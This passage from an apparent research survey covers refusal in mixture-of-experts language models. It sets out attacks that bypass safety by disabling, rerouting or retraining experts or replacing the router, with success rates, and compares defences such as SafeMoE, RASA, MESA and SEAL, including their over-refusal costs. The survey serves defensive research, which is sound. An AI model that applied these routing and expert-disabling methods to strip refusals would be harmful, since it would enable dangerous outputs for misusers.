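The researchers supplied the model with the same harmful prompt followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, both of which they provided themselves, and recorded which experts it used to process each text. As a control, they compared refusals of two different harmful prompts.

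The researchers also used harmless coding and translation tasks. They put a fixed text that made the model refuse in front of each task, and measured how much this changed the routing. They then compared the routing for coding with the routing for translation, using the same text in front of both.

The last comparison paired harmful prompts with harmless rewrites on a similar topic. For example, a request for instructions on stealing someone's identity became a request for instructions on getting a legal identity. The controls were random pairs of harmful prompts and random pairs of harmless ones.

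The table gives two measures of similarity. The overlap is the number of experts that are among the eight with the most weight for both inputs, counted in each layer and averaged over the layers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the router's weights for all the experts, p and q, with their average, m = ½(p + q). It is zero if the weights are identical and rises as they become more different.

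| What differs between the two inputs | Overlap (out of 8) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or compliance, GPT-oss | 7.92 | 0.043 |
| Harmful prompt, both refused, GPT-oss | 5.34 | 0.247 |
| Refusal or compliance, Qwen3-30B | 7.18 | 0.014 |
| Harmful prompt, both refused, Qwen3-30B | 6.71 | 0.349 |
| Refusal or compliance, DeepSeek-V2 | 7.84 | 0.005 |
| Harmful prompt, both refused, DeepSeek-V2 | 5.79 | 0.031 |
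| Refusal text added to a coding task | 7.04 | 0.010 |
| Refusal text added to a translation task | 7.68 | 0.035 |
| Coding or translation, both with refusal text | 2.93 | 0.338 |
| Harmful or harmless intent, similar topic | – | 0.101 |
| Two random harmful prompts | – | 0.236 |
| Two random harmless prompts | – | 0.228 |

Changing the topic altered the routing much more than changing the response or intent did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the router mostly selects experts by topic, and that refusal may depend on what happens inside those experts. For the toxic-gas request, the router would select chemistry experts whether or not the model refuses.

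This is good evidence against a separate route for refusals, but it does not rule out smaller differences. The comparison of refusal with compliance used the same prompt both times, so the model must have used the same experts to read it. The comparison therefore could not detect whether the router sent the prompt to special experts. It shows only that the model uses much the same experts to write a refusal as to write a harmful answer.

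Routing could also look very similar on average while a few important experts behaved differently. An overlap of 7.18 out of eight means that, on average, 0.82 of the leading experts in each Qwen3 layer differed. Over 48 layers, that comes to about 39 experts, more than three times the 12 that Lai and colleagues disabled.

The comparison of harmful and harmless intent is the most direct test of separate routing, but its result is the least clear. The divergence was 0.101, or 43% of the value for two random harmful prompts, so the routing did change. Some of the change may come from the wording, since the harmless versions often replaced several words and sometimes changed the subject slightly. The paper lists only seven pairs, which is too few for a precise estimate.

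Harmful and harmless prompts can appear to be routed more separately than they are when only the router's top choice is counted. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, counted how often each expert was the top choice for each kind of prompt. In GPT-oss, a small number of experts showed large differences. But this model runs four experts for each token, and the top choice gets only 1.1 times as much weight as the fourth. When Marbut and colleagues counted all four, most of the apparent concentration disappeared.

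Routing may matter more for safety that developers add later. Liang and colleagues trained MoE models to be safer by updating all their weights, and report that the improvement collapsed when they restored the original routing. Some of the improvement therefore seems to have come from sending requests to different experts, though the experts may instead have adapted to the new routing and worked poorly with the old one.

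Their own method trains only the experts they consider safety-critical, with the routing fixed, and then adjusts the router separately. Afterwards, those experts ran almost as often as before, but the model refused many more disguised requests. An expert's behaviour can therefore change a great deal while the router keeps selecting it. How much refusal depends on routing may vary with a model's training, so three comparisons on existing models cannot rule out separate routing for all MoE models.

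### Refusal outside the experts

Experts are only one part of each layer. Attention comes first and adds its output to the model's internal state, and then the experts read the result and add theirs. In simplified form, a layer computes

h′ = h + a + e,

where h is the state from earlier layers, a is the output of attention and e is the combined output of the selected experts. Because h′ is a sum, the difference between its averages on harmful and harmless prompts, which gives the refusal direction, is also a sum:

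difference in h′ = difference in h + difference in a + difference in e

A signal in h′ could therefore come from the experts, from attention or from earlier layers.

Marbut and colleagues tried to measure how much of the refusal signal comes from the experts in GPT-oss, Mixtral and OLMoE, a small open model. They first changed the models' behaviour with a direction estimated from the whole internal state, after which the models complied with 66% to 94% of harmful requests. They then estimated directions from the experts' outputs alone. At the same layer and token position, a direction from one expert had on average 54% of the effect of the whole-state direction, and directions from all the selected experts together had 61%. Marbut and colleagues attribute the rest to refusal signals that bypass the experts.

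When the researchers could choose the layer and the expert, a direction from a single expert had 78% of the full effect on average, with individual results ranging from 27% to 112%. This shows that a refusal signal is present in the expert's output, but not that the signal began there. Each expert reads h + a, so its output may reflect information about harm that attention or earlier layers had already added.

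The experts selected for their routing did not reliably have the most useful refusal signals. Marbut and colleagues found that the correlation between how strongly routing favoured an expert for harmful prompts and how much that expert's direction affected refusal ranged from −0.35 to +0.32 across models and settings. Experts selected for their routing did better than random ones in GPT-oss, but not in the other two models. In Mixtral with a safety instruction, the random experts had the higher average. Marbut and colleagues conclude that the refusal signals they used differ from the patterns in expert routing.

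This weakens the case for identifying safety experts by how often they run, but it doesn't directly test the experts in *SAFEX*, because Marbut and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, while Lai and colleagues compared plain harmful prompts with disguised ones. Marbut and colleagues suggest that their measure may pick out experts that detect harm, and that a different measure might find the ones that produce refusals.

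Attention could explain some of the signal that bypasses the experts. When the researchers added a system prompt with safety instructions, the average share of the full effect produced by directions from experts at the fixed location fell from 76% to under half. In Mixtral with the longest safety instructions, one expert at that location had 1% of the full effect, while an expert at a freely chosen location had 94%. Marbut and colleagues hypothesise that experts handle refusal learned in training, while attention applies instructions from the prompt. Testing this would require isolating attention as they isolated the experts.

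Studies of reasoning models offer some evidence that attention plays a role in refusal. Attention consists of parallel units, called heads, that each gather different information from earlier tokens. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that some heads make refusal more likely and a small fraction strongly suppress it. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identifies heads that support refusal, the most influential of which are in the lower layers, and confirms their effect by changing their activity.

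Attention can also affect which experts run, because it changes the state that forms the router's input. In an experiment on factual knowledge, *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that suppressing a single attention head in a Qwen MoE model reduced the average weight the router gave to the top four experts by 54%. The experiment did not involve refusal, but it shows that changing attention can change how much the experts contribute. If suppressing a head lowers a refusal rate, the head might have produced part of the refusal itself, or it might have helped the router select an expert that did.

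Larger models also seem to produce refusal through several groups of weights working together. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) found that no single group of weights accounted for most of the refusal behaviour in a 320-billion-parameter MoE model.

### Which claims are compatible

A dozen experts may matter far more to refusal than any other dozen, while attention and thousands of other experts together contribute most of it. This fits the results for Qwen3, where disabling 12 experts had a large effect but most refusals remained.

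Refusal could also be concentrated in certain experts because the router selects experts by topic. Those selected for chemistry, fraud or computer security may have learned to refuse dangerous requests in their own subjects. They would then matter a great deal for refusal without being reserved for it. The comparisons by Zhang and colleagues conflict with the idea that a separate route handles most refusals, at least in the models they tested, but a few experts could still run somewhat more often on harmful requests.

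An experiment could distinguish these claims using pairs of prompts that differ by only one or two words, one harmful and one harmless. Researchers would first run the harmless prompt and record which experts the router selected and what each part of the model output. They would then run the harmful prompt several times, each time replacing either the router's selection or one part's output with the recorded version, and measure how often the model still refused.

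| Part replaced in the harmful run | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The router's selection of experts | Separate routing predicts that most refusal disappears. |
| The outputs of a few chosen experts | Concentration predicts a much larger drop than with equally busy experts from the same layers. |
| All attention outputs, or all expert outputs | Joint production predicts that neither part alone explains refusal, because some survives both replacements or because either one removes it. |

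The tests that replace outputs would have to keep the router's selection from the harmful prompt, because otherwise a change in attention could also change which experts are selected. The researchers would also need to check that the responses remained coherent and that the same changes did not damage answers to harmless questions. They could then run the experiment in reverse, inserting outputs from the harmful run into the harmless one. If a few experts are enough to produce refusal, inserting their outputs should make the model refuse a harmless request.

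Repeating the tests on separate topics would show whether refusal always depends on the same experts. If disabling one group lowers refusal equally for chemistry, fraud and malicious code, those experts support refusal in general. If each topic depends on a different group, the model stores refusal separately in each topic's experts, much as a developer might train it separately into each adapter. Training the chemistry experts to refuse more reliably would then do little to improve refusal of a request that the router sends to the coding experts.

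## Bypassing safety by switching off or rerouting experts

If a model refuses a harmful request because certain experts run, anything that stops them from running can remove the refusal. Suppose a router normally selects experts 3 and 5 for a question about making a toxic gas. Expert 3 adds 0.6 to the simplified refusal score and the rest of the model contributes −0.2, so the total is +0.4 and the model refuses. If the router replaces expert 3 with expert 4, which adds nothing to the score, the total falls to −0.2 and the model complies. The model still has the chemistry knowledge stored in expert 5, attention and its other layers, so its answer may be competent. *MESA* and Lai and colleagues both trace a weakness of MoE models to this reliance on a few experts.

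The model's remaining ability depends on what else the disabled expert does. Routers seem to select experts mostly by topic, so an expert that matters for refusing chemistry requests may also provide some of the model's chemistry knowledge. Disabling it would make the model refuse fewer of these requests but also reduce its ability to answer them.

### Prompts, training and weights

*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on MoE models into three levels according to what the attacker controls. The table applies these levels to hosted models, which people use through a provider's website or programming interface, and to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

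| Access | What the person can change | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The wording of a request | Yes | Yes |
| Further training | The training data, and sometimes the training method | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning | Yes |
| Control of the weights | Any part of the model, including the router | No, unless the weights leak | Yes |

The attack in *Misrouter* (2026) uses only prompts to exploit routing, so it is the most relevant to hosted models. Meng and colleagues used further training to raise four MoE models' rates of compliance with harmful requests from 6%–61% to 53%–94%. *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports average attack success rates of 90% and 98% on two sets of harmful prompts after changing the routing inside models from four families. *GateBreaker* (2025) reports a 60.9% success rate with unsafe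 images on five MoE models that accept image input.

Lai and colleagues also needed control of the model to disable its experts. Such results show how much less often a model could refuse if its routing changed for some other reason. They do not measure the risk from ordinary users, who can only type into a hosted chatbot and cannot switch off experts.

The middle level covers both fine-tuning through a provider and training a downloaded model. A provider runs the training itself on the customer's data, so it can add safeguards that the customer cannot remove. Someone who trains a downloaded model can leave those safeguards out.

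### What counts as a successful attack

Disabling or retraining experts can make a model's answers incoherent, so a judge that counts every non-refusal as a success overstates the harm the attack makes possible.

The most effective version of Zhang and colleagues' attack, which retrains selected experts, had a raw success rate of 92.5%. Counting only high-quality responses reduced this to 61.5%, so about a third of the apparent successes did not meet the stricter standard.

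Meng and colleagues had a language model label each response as a refusal, compliance or unclear, and counted only compliance as a success, so off-topic answers did not raise the attack success rate. However, a response labelled as compliance may still give instructions that are wrong or unusable. Researchers would need to check the content of the answers to find out, and could test the altered model on harmless questions from the same field to see how much ability it had kept.

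### Routing drift without an attacker

A model's routing can also change when a developer fine-tunes it on harmless data. In *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) trained three MoE models on about 5,500 ordinary instructions and checked at intervals how they routed harmful instructions. As training went on, the routing moved further from the original and the models gave more harmful responses. Training data that included harmful examples had a much larger effect on both routing and responses.

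This happened although Kim and colleagues' LoRA settings put adapters only in the attention layers. The adapters left the weights of the router and the experts alone. A router computes its scores from the internal state it receives,

s = Rh,

where R is the router's weight matrix and h is the state after attention. If an adapter changes h by δ, the scores change by Rδ even though R is frozen. Suppose the highest-scoring expert has a score of 2.0 and the next has 1.8. A change that lowers the first by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.2 gives 1.9 and 2.0, so the second expert now comes first. An adapter for summarising meetings could in this way affect which experts process a request for a weapon, without modifying a single expert.

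To measure the drift in one layer, Kim and colleagues convert the router's scores into weights that add up to one. They compare the original model's weights, p, with the fine-tuned model's weights, q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

drift = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), summed over all the experts i in the layer.

They take this measurement at the last token of a harmful instruction, just before the model starts to answer. The drift is zero if p and q are identical.

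The measure does not directly show whether different experts run. Suppose the router selects two of a layer's four experts. If the weights change from (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1), the drift is 0.44, but the first two experts still run and only their shares of the output change. If the weights change from (0.50, 0.20, 0.18, 0.12) to (0.50, 0.18, 0.20, 0.12), the drift is only 0.002, yet the third expert replaces the second. A developer who wants to know whether a particular expert has dropped out would also have to check which experts the router selected.

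In OLMoE, which has 16 layers, drift was much larger in the upper layers than in the lower ones. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because models usually begin to distinguish harmful content only after their middle layers.

Drift and harmful responses were strongly correlated in all three models. The correlation alone is weak evidence that drift caused the harmful responses, because both tend to rise as training continues. Kim and colleagues' *SafeMoE* slides report a more direct test, which restored the original model's routing weights in the fine-tuned model at several points in training. Harmful responses fell even though the rest of the model kept its new weights, so the routing changes caused some of the loss of safety. The test does not rule out damage elsewhere in the model, and using the old routing with a changed model may affect its answers in other ways.

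Measuring drift takes little computing, because the model only has to read the harmful instructions, not answer them. A company could use it as an early warning while training an adapter. But a low reading would not show that the resulting model is safe, since an adapter can also change what the selected experts and attention contribute.

### Penalising the drift

Kim and colleagues' method, SafeMoE, penalises drift during fine-tuning. The penalty is

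penalty = average of Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) over 100 harmful instructions and all layers.

Before training, the developer records the original model's routing for the 100 instructions. The developer then alternates ordinary training on the task with short periods of training on the penalty, by default once per pass through the task data. This added about 2% to the training time.

Before computing p and q, SafeMoE divides the router's scores by a number τ. Smaller values of τ concentrate the penalty on the experts with the highest weights. With τ = 0.5, for example, a 2:1 ratio between two experts' weights becomes 4:1. The researchers chose the smallest τ that kept the loss in task performance to about 1%.

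In the main test, models were trained to summarise conversations or write database queries, using data that also contained harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that Llama Guard 4 judged unsafe. The last two columns give task scores out of 100.

| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | With safety examples | SafeMoE | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, SafeMoE |
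|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summaries | 0 | 62 | 46 | 5 | 49.3 | 48.9 |
| OLMoE, queries | 0 | 64 | 41 | 17 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | 3 | 49 | 11 | 0 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, queries | 3 | 37 | 8 | 1 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | 0 | 70 | 25 | 1 | 52.0 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, queries | 0 | 72 | 21 | 4 | 70.1 | 69.1 |

In every comparison, models trained with SafeMoE gave fewer harmful responses than models trained with safety examples mixed into the data, and task scores changed by at most one point. Three other defences, designed for models without experts, generally did much worse than SafeMoE. SafeMoE was least effective on OLMoE, where 17% of responses were harmful after training on database queries.

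The method also worked on five larger models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral-8x22B. After training on harmful examples alone, these models gave harmful responses to 67% to 84% of the prompts, compared with 2% to 8% when the training included SafeMoE. The general-knowledge score of gpt-oss still fell even with SafeMoE, from 85.4% to 79.6%, compared with 77.5% after ordinary training.

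The penalty may not be needed in every layer. Applying it only to the upper half of OLMoE's layers made the model about as safe as applying it everywhere, while applying it only to the lower layers helped much less. This fits the pattern of drift, but Kim and colleagues tested it on only one model and one task.

The published scores for SafeMoE come from training that included harmful examples. An ordinary developer with harmless data would see less drift and benefit less from preventing it. The paper also doesn't report over-refusal. Liang and colleagues measured it when they compared SafeMoE with their own method, and found that it rose from 17% to 22% in OLMoE and from 5% to 23% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used different training data, so the increase may not apply to Kim and colleagues' models.

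SafeMoE's protection also depends on the experts staying safe. Zhang and colleagues' attack still succeeded 53.5% of the time against Qwen3 with SafeMoE applied. The penalty kept harmful requests on their original route, but the experts on that route had learned to comply. However, when Kim and colleagues trained all of OLMoE's weights, including its experts, SafeMoE kept harmful responses to 2%. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues concentrated their training on selected experts.

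### Repairing experts before training the router

SafeMoE tries to keep a model as safe as it was before fine-tuning. It has no way to correct requests that the original model already answered, such as many disguised ones. Liang and colleagues' method, RASA, addresses those requests by changing the experts first and the router second:

1. Collect pairs of prompts with the same harmful aim, one plain and one disguised, where the model refuses the plain version and answers the disguised one.
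2. Find the experts that run more often on the disguised prompts than on the plain ones.
3. Freeze the router and train only those experts to refuse the disguised prompts, using refusals with varied wording.
4. Freeze the experts and train the router to treat disguised prompts more like their plain versions.
5. Repeat the process, for three rounds in the main experiments.

In the fourth step, the loss is

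loss = average over layers of Σ p̄ᵢ log(p̄ᵢ / q̄ᵢ),

where p̄ is the average routing for the plain prompts and q̄ the average for the disguised ones. SafeMoE applies nearly the same formula to one prompt in two versions of the model. RASA applies it to two versions of a prompt in one model.

Training the experts first is meant to stop the model from learning to send disguised requests to experts that already refuse, while leaving the other experts unchanged. Liang and colleagues use this shortcut to explain why safety fell sharply when they trained all the weights and then restored the original routing. In OLMoE, restoring the routing reduced the share of harmless responses from at least 99% to between 54% and 61%. After RASA, it reduced the share only from 100% to between 94% and 96%.

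The next table gives attack success rates for three kinds of disguise. RASA and SafeMoE were each trained on a mixture of all three. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and the over-refusal rates again come from XSTest.

| Model and method | Altered characters (%) | Nested story (%) | Persuasive wording (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 53 | 90 | 76 | 17 |
| OLMoE, SafeMoE | 47 | 82 | 70 | 22 |
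| OLMoE, RASA | 0 | 0 | 2 | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B, original | 96 | 96 | 91 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B, SafeMoE | 88 | 92 | 87 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B, RASA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

RASA stopped nearly all of these attacks without lowering general ability much, but Qwen3 became almost five times as likely to refuse a harmless prompt. Training all of Qwen3's weights caused far more over-refusal, between 50% and 97%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a second, slightly stricter judge, the attack success rate against RASA's version of OLMoE was 4% to 7%.

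Training gave uneven protection against disguises it did not include. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3 only on persuasive wording, attacks with altered characters succeeded every time and nested stories succeeded 94% of the time. The same training in OLMoE cut the success rate of nested stories from 90% to 42%. Protection from training on a mix of disguises carried over to a separate set of harmful aims, with attack success rates of 1% to 13% in OLMoE, but these attacks used the same kinds of disguise as the training data.

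The selected experts mattered to the repaired model's safety. Restoring the old weights of just those experts reduced the share of harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while doing the same to an equal number of random experts reduced it only to 92%. Copying the repaired experts into the original OLMoE raised the share from 10% to 74%. These results show where RASA put the new safety behaviour, but not that only these experts could have held it. In a separate experiment, training random experts also stopped the attacks used in training, though over-refusal was 22 to 72 points higher than with RASA.

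### The router step and over-refusal

Changing an expert also changes the internal states that later routers receive. According to Liang and colleagues, harmless requests can then drift towards the experts newly trained to refuse. The router step is meant to limit this. The table shows over-refusal with and without that step, for models trained on one disguise at a time.

| Model | Disguise in training | Full RASA (%) | Without the router step (%) |
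|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Altered characters | 12 | 24 |
| OLMoE | Nested story | 12 | 14 |
| OLMoE | Persuasive wording | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B | Altered characters | 12 | 14 |
| Qwen3-30B | Nested story | 9 | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | Persuasive wording | 16 | 14 |

Skipping the router step doubled over-refusal in the first row, a rise of 12 points. Across the six settings, over-refusal rose by four points on average, though it fell in one. The step therefore seems useful, but its benefit varies a lot. In one Qwen3 setting, skipping it improved resistance to an unfamiliar disguise by 40 points, which doesn't fit the claim that the step is needed to protect against new attacks.

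Training the router without repairing the experts had almost no effect on attack success. When requests to OLMoE were disguised as nested stories, the attack success rate was 92%, compared with 90% for the original model. If disguises worked mainly by routing requests away from the experts that produce refusals, making the routing more like that for plain prompts should have restored many of the refusals. This suggests that the disguises also change computation inside the experts or in attention. The evidence is not conclusive, because RASA matches average routing and individual tokens may still have taken different routes.

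Liang and colleagues also used knowledge of RASA to build an attack meant to avoid the repaired experts. It succeeded against the original OLMoE in 85% of cases, against the fully retrained version in 60% and against RASA in 12%. Designing the attack required access to the model's internals, but the attack itself changed only the prompt.

Conversations were harder to defend. Training RASA on harmful conversations written by people reduced attack success on similar conversations from 82% to 32% for OLMoE and from 94% to 24% for Qwen3. Against automated attackers that adjusted each message to the model's last reply, a version of RASA designed for conversations still failed about half the time. These attacks need only prompts, so they are a more realistic threat to a hosted model than attacks that disable its experts.

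### Someone who can replace the router

Routing defences depend on the model running with its trained router. A hosting company can ensure this, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot, because anyone who has the weights can replace the router or override its choices. SafeMoE's penalty cannot prevent this because it has no effect after training ends. Meng and colleagues raise this objection against defences that guard the router, and they also apply it to RASA, because repaired experts can refuse only the requests that reach them.

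RASA kept most of its safety under the original model's routing, but an attacker could use a replacement router that sends every harmful request to experts RASA never trained. The attack that tried to avoid the repaired experts did not test this case, because it left the router in place.

A stronger preference for safe experts would not solve the problem. *Misrouter* warns that making the router more likely to select them for every input would interfere with the specialisation that makes separate experts useful. The preference would also be lost if the router were removed. Some defences instead put safety in parts of the model that run whichever experts are selected, so that changing the route at least cannot bypass those parts.

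A company that downloads a model can check whether anyone has altered the weights by comparing the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the publisher's. This protects the company from a tampered copy, but it doesn't stop someone from altering the model on purpose and running it on their own computer.

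## Spreading safety over experts or placing it in one that always runs

Defences that guard the router fail if someone replaces it. A developer can instead try to make refusal depend less on which experts run. One way is to train many routed experts to refuse, so that most routes pass through some of them. Another is to train the shared expert, which runs on every token whatever the router selects.

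### Training many experts to refuse

*MESA* describes a method of the same name that spreads safety training over routed experts. The paper has no single measure of how concentrated safety is before the method is applied. The researchers counted how often the router selected each expert on 500 safety examples and 500 general ones, and found that it used a narrower group for the safety examples. They also disabled the five or ten experts most used on safety data. In most settings, this lowered safety scores more than disabling random experts did, but random experts are a weak control, as in the DeepSeek-R1 experiment.

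To choose which experts to train, MESA gives each one a cost:

C(f) = 1 / [(f + α)(100 − f)²]

Here f is the expert's percentile rank by use on the mixed examples, with 0 for the most used and 100 for the least, and α is a constant. With α = 20, the setting for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the cost is lowest at f = 20. It is 1.28 times that minimum for the most used expert and 6.4 times that minimum for an expert at f = 80.

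The formula avoids the busiest experts because those that already handled most safety data gained little from more training. It avoids rarely used experts because training them damaged general ability. *MESA* also gives a theoretical reason to avoid rarely used experts. If an expert runs with probability p, the smallest router change that noticeably raises its use is proportional to 1/√p, so an expert that runs a hundredth as often needs a change about ten times as large. The paper also argues that rarely used experts are especially fragile, but this argument relies on an unproven assumption about how sharply their errors grow.

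MESA prefers low-cost experts that the original model already used fairly often. It trains 15% of the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, or about 614 of Qwen's 6,144. The experts and the router learn together, with

loss = error on the training answers + γ Σ πᵢ log(πᵢ / qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the router's current weight for expert i, πᵢ is its target weight and γ sets the strength of the routing penalty. For a harmless prompt, the target is the original model's weight, pᵢ. For a harmful prompt, the target is proportional to

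pᵢ exp(−Cᵢ/ε),

where ε controls how closely the new routing follows the old. Suppose the original router gives two experts weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and Cᵢ/ε is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The targets become 0.46 and 0.54, so the cheaper expert now gets more of the weight. SafeMoE, in contrast, keeps harmful prompts on their original route.

The table compares MESA with other safety training methods on the same two models. The safety columns give the percentage of responses that a judge model classified as safe on two sets of jailbreaks. One of the sets, Strata, includes difficult jailbreaks written as coding tasks.

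| Model and safety training | WildJailbreak, safe (%) | Strata, safe (%) | School mathematics (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, none added | 43.4 | 70.5 | 56.0 | 46.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, all weights | 77.7 | 92.0 | 16.2 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, reinforcement learning | 44.1 | 64.0 | 59.1 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, *SAFEX* repair | 64.0 | 81.0 | 63.5 | 44.2 |
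| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MESA | 90.9 | 95.0 | 66.1 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, none added | 75.3 | 88.0 | 96.7 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, all weights | 95.0 | 88.5 | 65.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, reinforcement learning | 94.4 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, *SAFEX* repair | 96.4 | 91.0 | 96.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, MESA | 97.7 | 99.0 | 96.4 | 69.4 |

MESA had the best safety scores in the table, except that Stair-DPO made Qwen slightly safer on WildJailbreak, at 98.6%. Stair-DPO left Qwen less safe than MESA did on Strata, at 87.5%. MESA barely reduced DeepSeek's general ability, but Qwen lost six points on this programming test and fell from 54.0% to 49.5% on graduate-level science questions. Qwen gained about two points on another programming test. Reinforcement learning made Qwen nearly as safe as MESA did, with smaller losses, but did little to make DeepSeek safer.

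Training every expert was much more damaging, reducing accuracy in school mathematics from 56.0% to 8.3% for DeepSeek and from 96.7% to 31.2% for Qwen. Training only carefully chosen experts and the router, without the routing penalty, prevented part of Qwen's loss, leaving it at 49.2%. Adding the penalty brought the score back to 96.4%. In Qwen, specialisation therefore seems to depend at least as much on keeping harmless prompts on their usual routes as on leaving most experts unchanged.

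### Redundancy across experts

MESA spreads safety over only some of the experts. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that each of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48 layers has 128 routed experts and uses eight per token. If MESA trains the same share of experts in every layer, about 10%, then about 13 experts per layer have had safety training and 115 have not. A token routed at random would pass through about 8 × 48 × 0.1 = 38 trained experts, so an accidental change in routing is unlikely to miss them all. But an attacker who controls the router and knows which experts MESA trained could pick eight of the other 115 in every layer.

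The masking tests do not cover that case, because they disabled at most ten experts. In those tests MESA usually kept more of its safety than the original model or the *SAFEX* repair. The researchers also tried Jiang and colleagues' routing attack on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It succeeded in 15.4% of cases against the *SAFEX* repair, and never against MESA or ordinary training of all the weights. MESA therefore resisted this attack no better than full training did, but unlike full training it preserved the model's ability to do mathematics.

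There is some evidence that training spread safety behaviour to experts used for other tasks. Before training, the experts most used for safety data overlapped by less than 7% with those most used for a coding test. After training, the coding experts overlapped more with those most used on Strata, by up to 23% in DeepSeek. This could help with jailbreaks written as code, since routers seem to select experts mostly by topic. However, the overlap only shows which experts ran, not which ones caused the refusals.

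Liang and colleagues also got their best balance of safety and ability by training about 10% to 15% of the experts. *MESA* does not report over-refusal, which tests of mathematics or programming would hardly reveal. MESA's routing penalty may limit it, as RASA's router step usually did, but RASA still made Qwen3-30B-A3B refuse far more harmless prompts.

### Why some models have a shared expert

Spreading one behaviour over hundreds of experts reintroduces the kind of duplication that shared experts are meant to remove. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, argued that tokens sent to different experts often need the same common knowledge, so many experts waste capacity learning it separately. Their design puts that knowledge in experts that every token uses, which leaves the routed experts free to specialise. With Sⱼ for the shared experts, the output of the layer becomes

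y = Σ Sⱼ(x) + Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x).

The router selects correspondingly fewer experts to keep computation constant. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that shared experts need less data than routed ones to reach the same accuracy.

Meng and colleagues list the model families that use shared experts, including DeepSeek's V2, V3, R1 and V4, Kimi K2, Llama 4, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, the GLM series from 4.5 and Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. In Alibaba's Qwen family, Qwen1.5-MoE, Qwen2-MoE, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 have shared experts, but Qwen3-30B-A3B does not. Mixtral has none either. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers tried a shared expert and dropped it because the extra computation slowed the model down without a measurable gain in quality.

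### Training only the shared expert

Meng and colleagues' method, SEAL, attaches a LoRA adapter of rank 64 to the three weight matrices of every shared expert and freezes everything else. It resembles the safety adapters for dense models, but it changes only one part of each layer. For Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 24 layers, an internal width of 2,048 and a shared expert 5,632 neurons wide, the number of trained parameters is

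24 × 3 × 64 × (2,048 + 5,632) = 35.4 million,

or 0.25% of the model. For DeepSeekMoE-16B, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the shares are 0.22%, 0.11% and 0.06%.

The adapter learns from 41,251 prompts, each with a safer answer and a less safe one. The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

loss = −log σ(β(a − b)),

where σ is the logistic function, a is how much training has raised the log-probability of the safer answer, b is the same for the less safe answer, and β is 0.1. Both a and b start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. If a rises to 5 and b falls to −5, the loss drops to 0.31.

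A variant, SEAL++, is meant to preserve safety behaviour that the shared expert already has. It finds neurons whose average activity differs by an unusually large amount between harmful and harmless prompts, and penalises changes to the weights connected to them. These neurons were less common in shared experts than in routed ones (63% to 89% as common), so the reason to use the shared expert is that it always runs.

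The next table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests. In the malicious fine-tuning test, the attacker trained the whole model on 300 harmful examples. The last column is an average over five tests of general ability.

| Model | Version | Plain requests (%) | After malicious fine-tuning (%) | Jailbreaks (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Original | 27.5 | 86.9 | 66.4 | 49.9 |
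| Qwen1.5-MoE | SEAL | 15.6 | 74.3 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | SEAL++ | 13.1 | 72.5 | 56.5 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeekMoE | Original | 61.3 | 94.1 | 70.1 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeekMoE | SEAL | 8.5 | 86.5 | 46.8 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeekMoE | SEAL++ | 9.9 | 87.5 | 46.7 | 43.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Original | 20.7 | 77.8 | 53.6 | 61.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | SEAL | 2.4 | 48.9 | 33.8 | 60.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | SEAL++ | 1.8 | 58.5 | 33.2 | 60.1 |
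| Qwen3.5 | Original | 5.8 | 53.2 | 31.9 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | SEAL | 1.1 | 47.1 | 24.0 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | SEAL++ | 1.7 | 33.8 | 22.8 | 69.4 |

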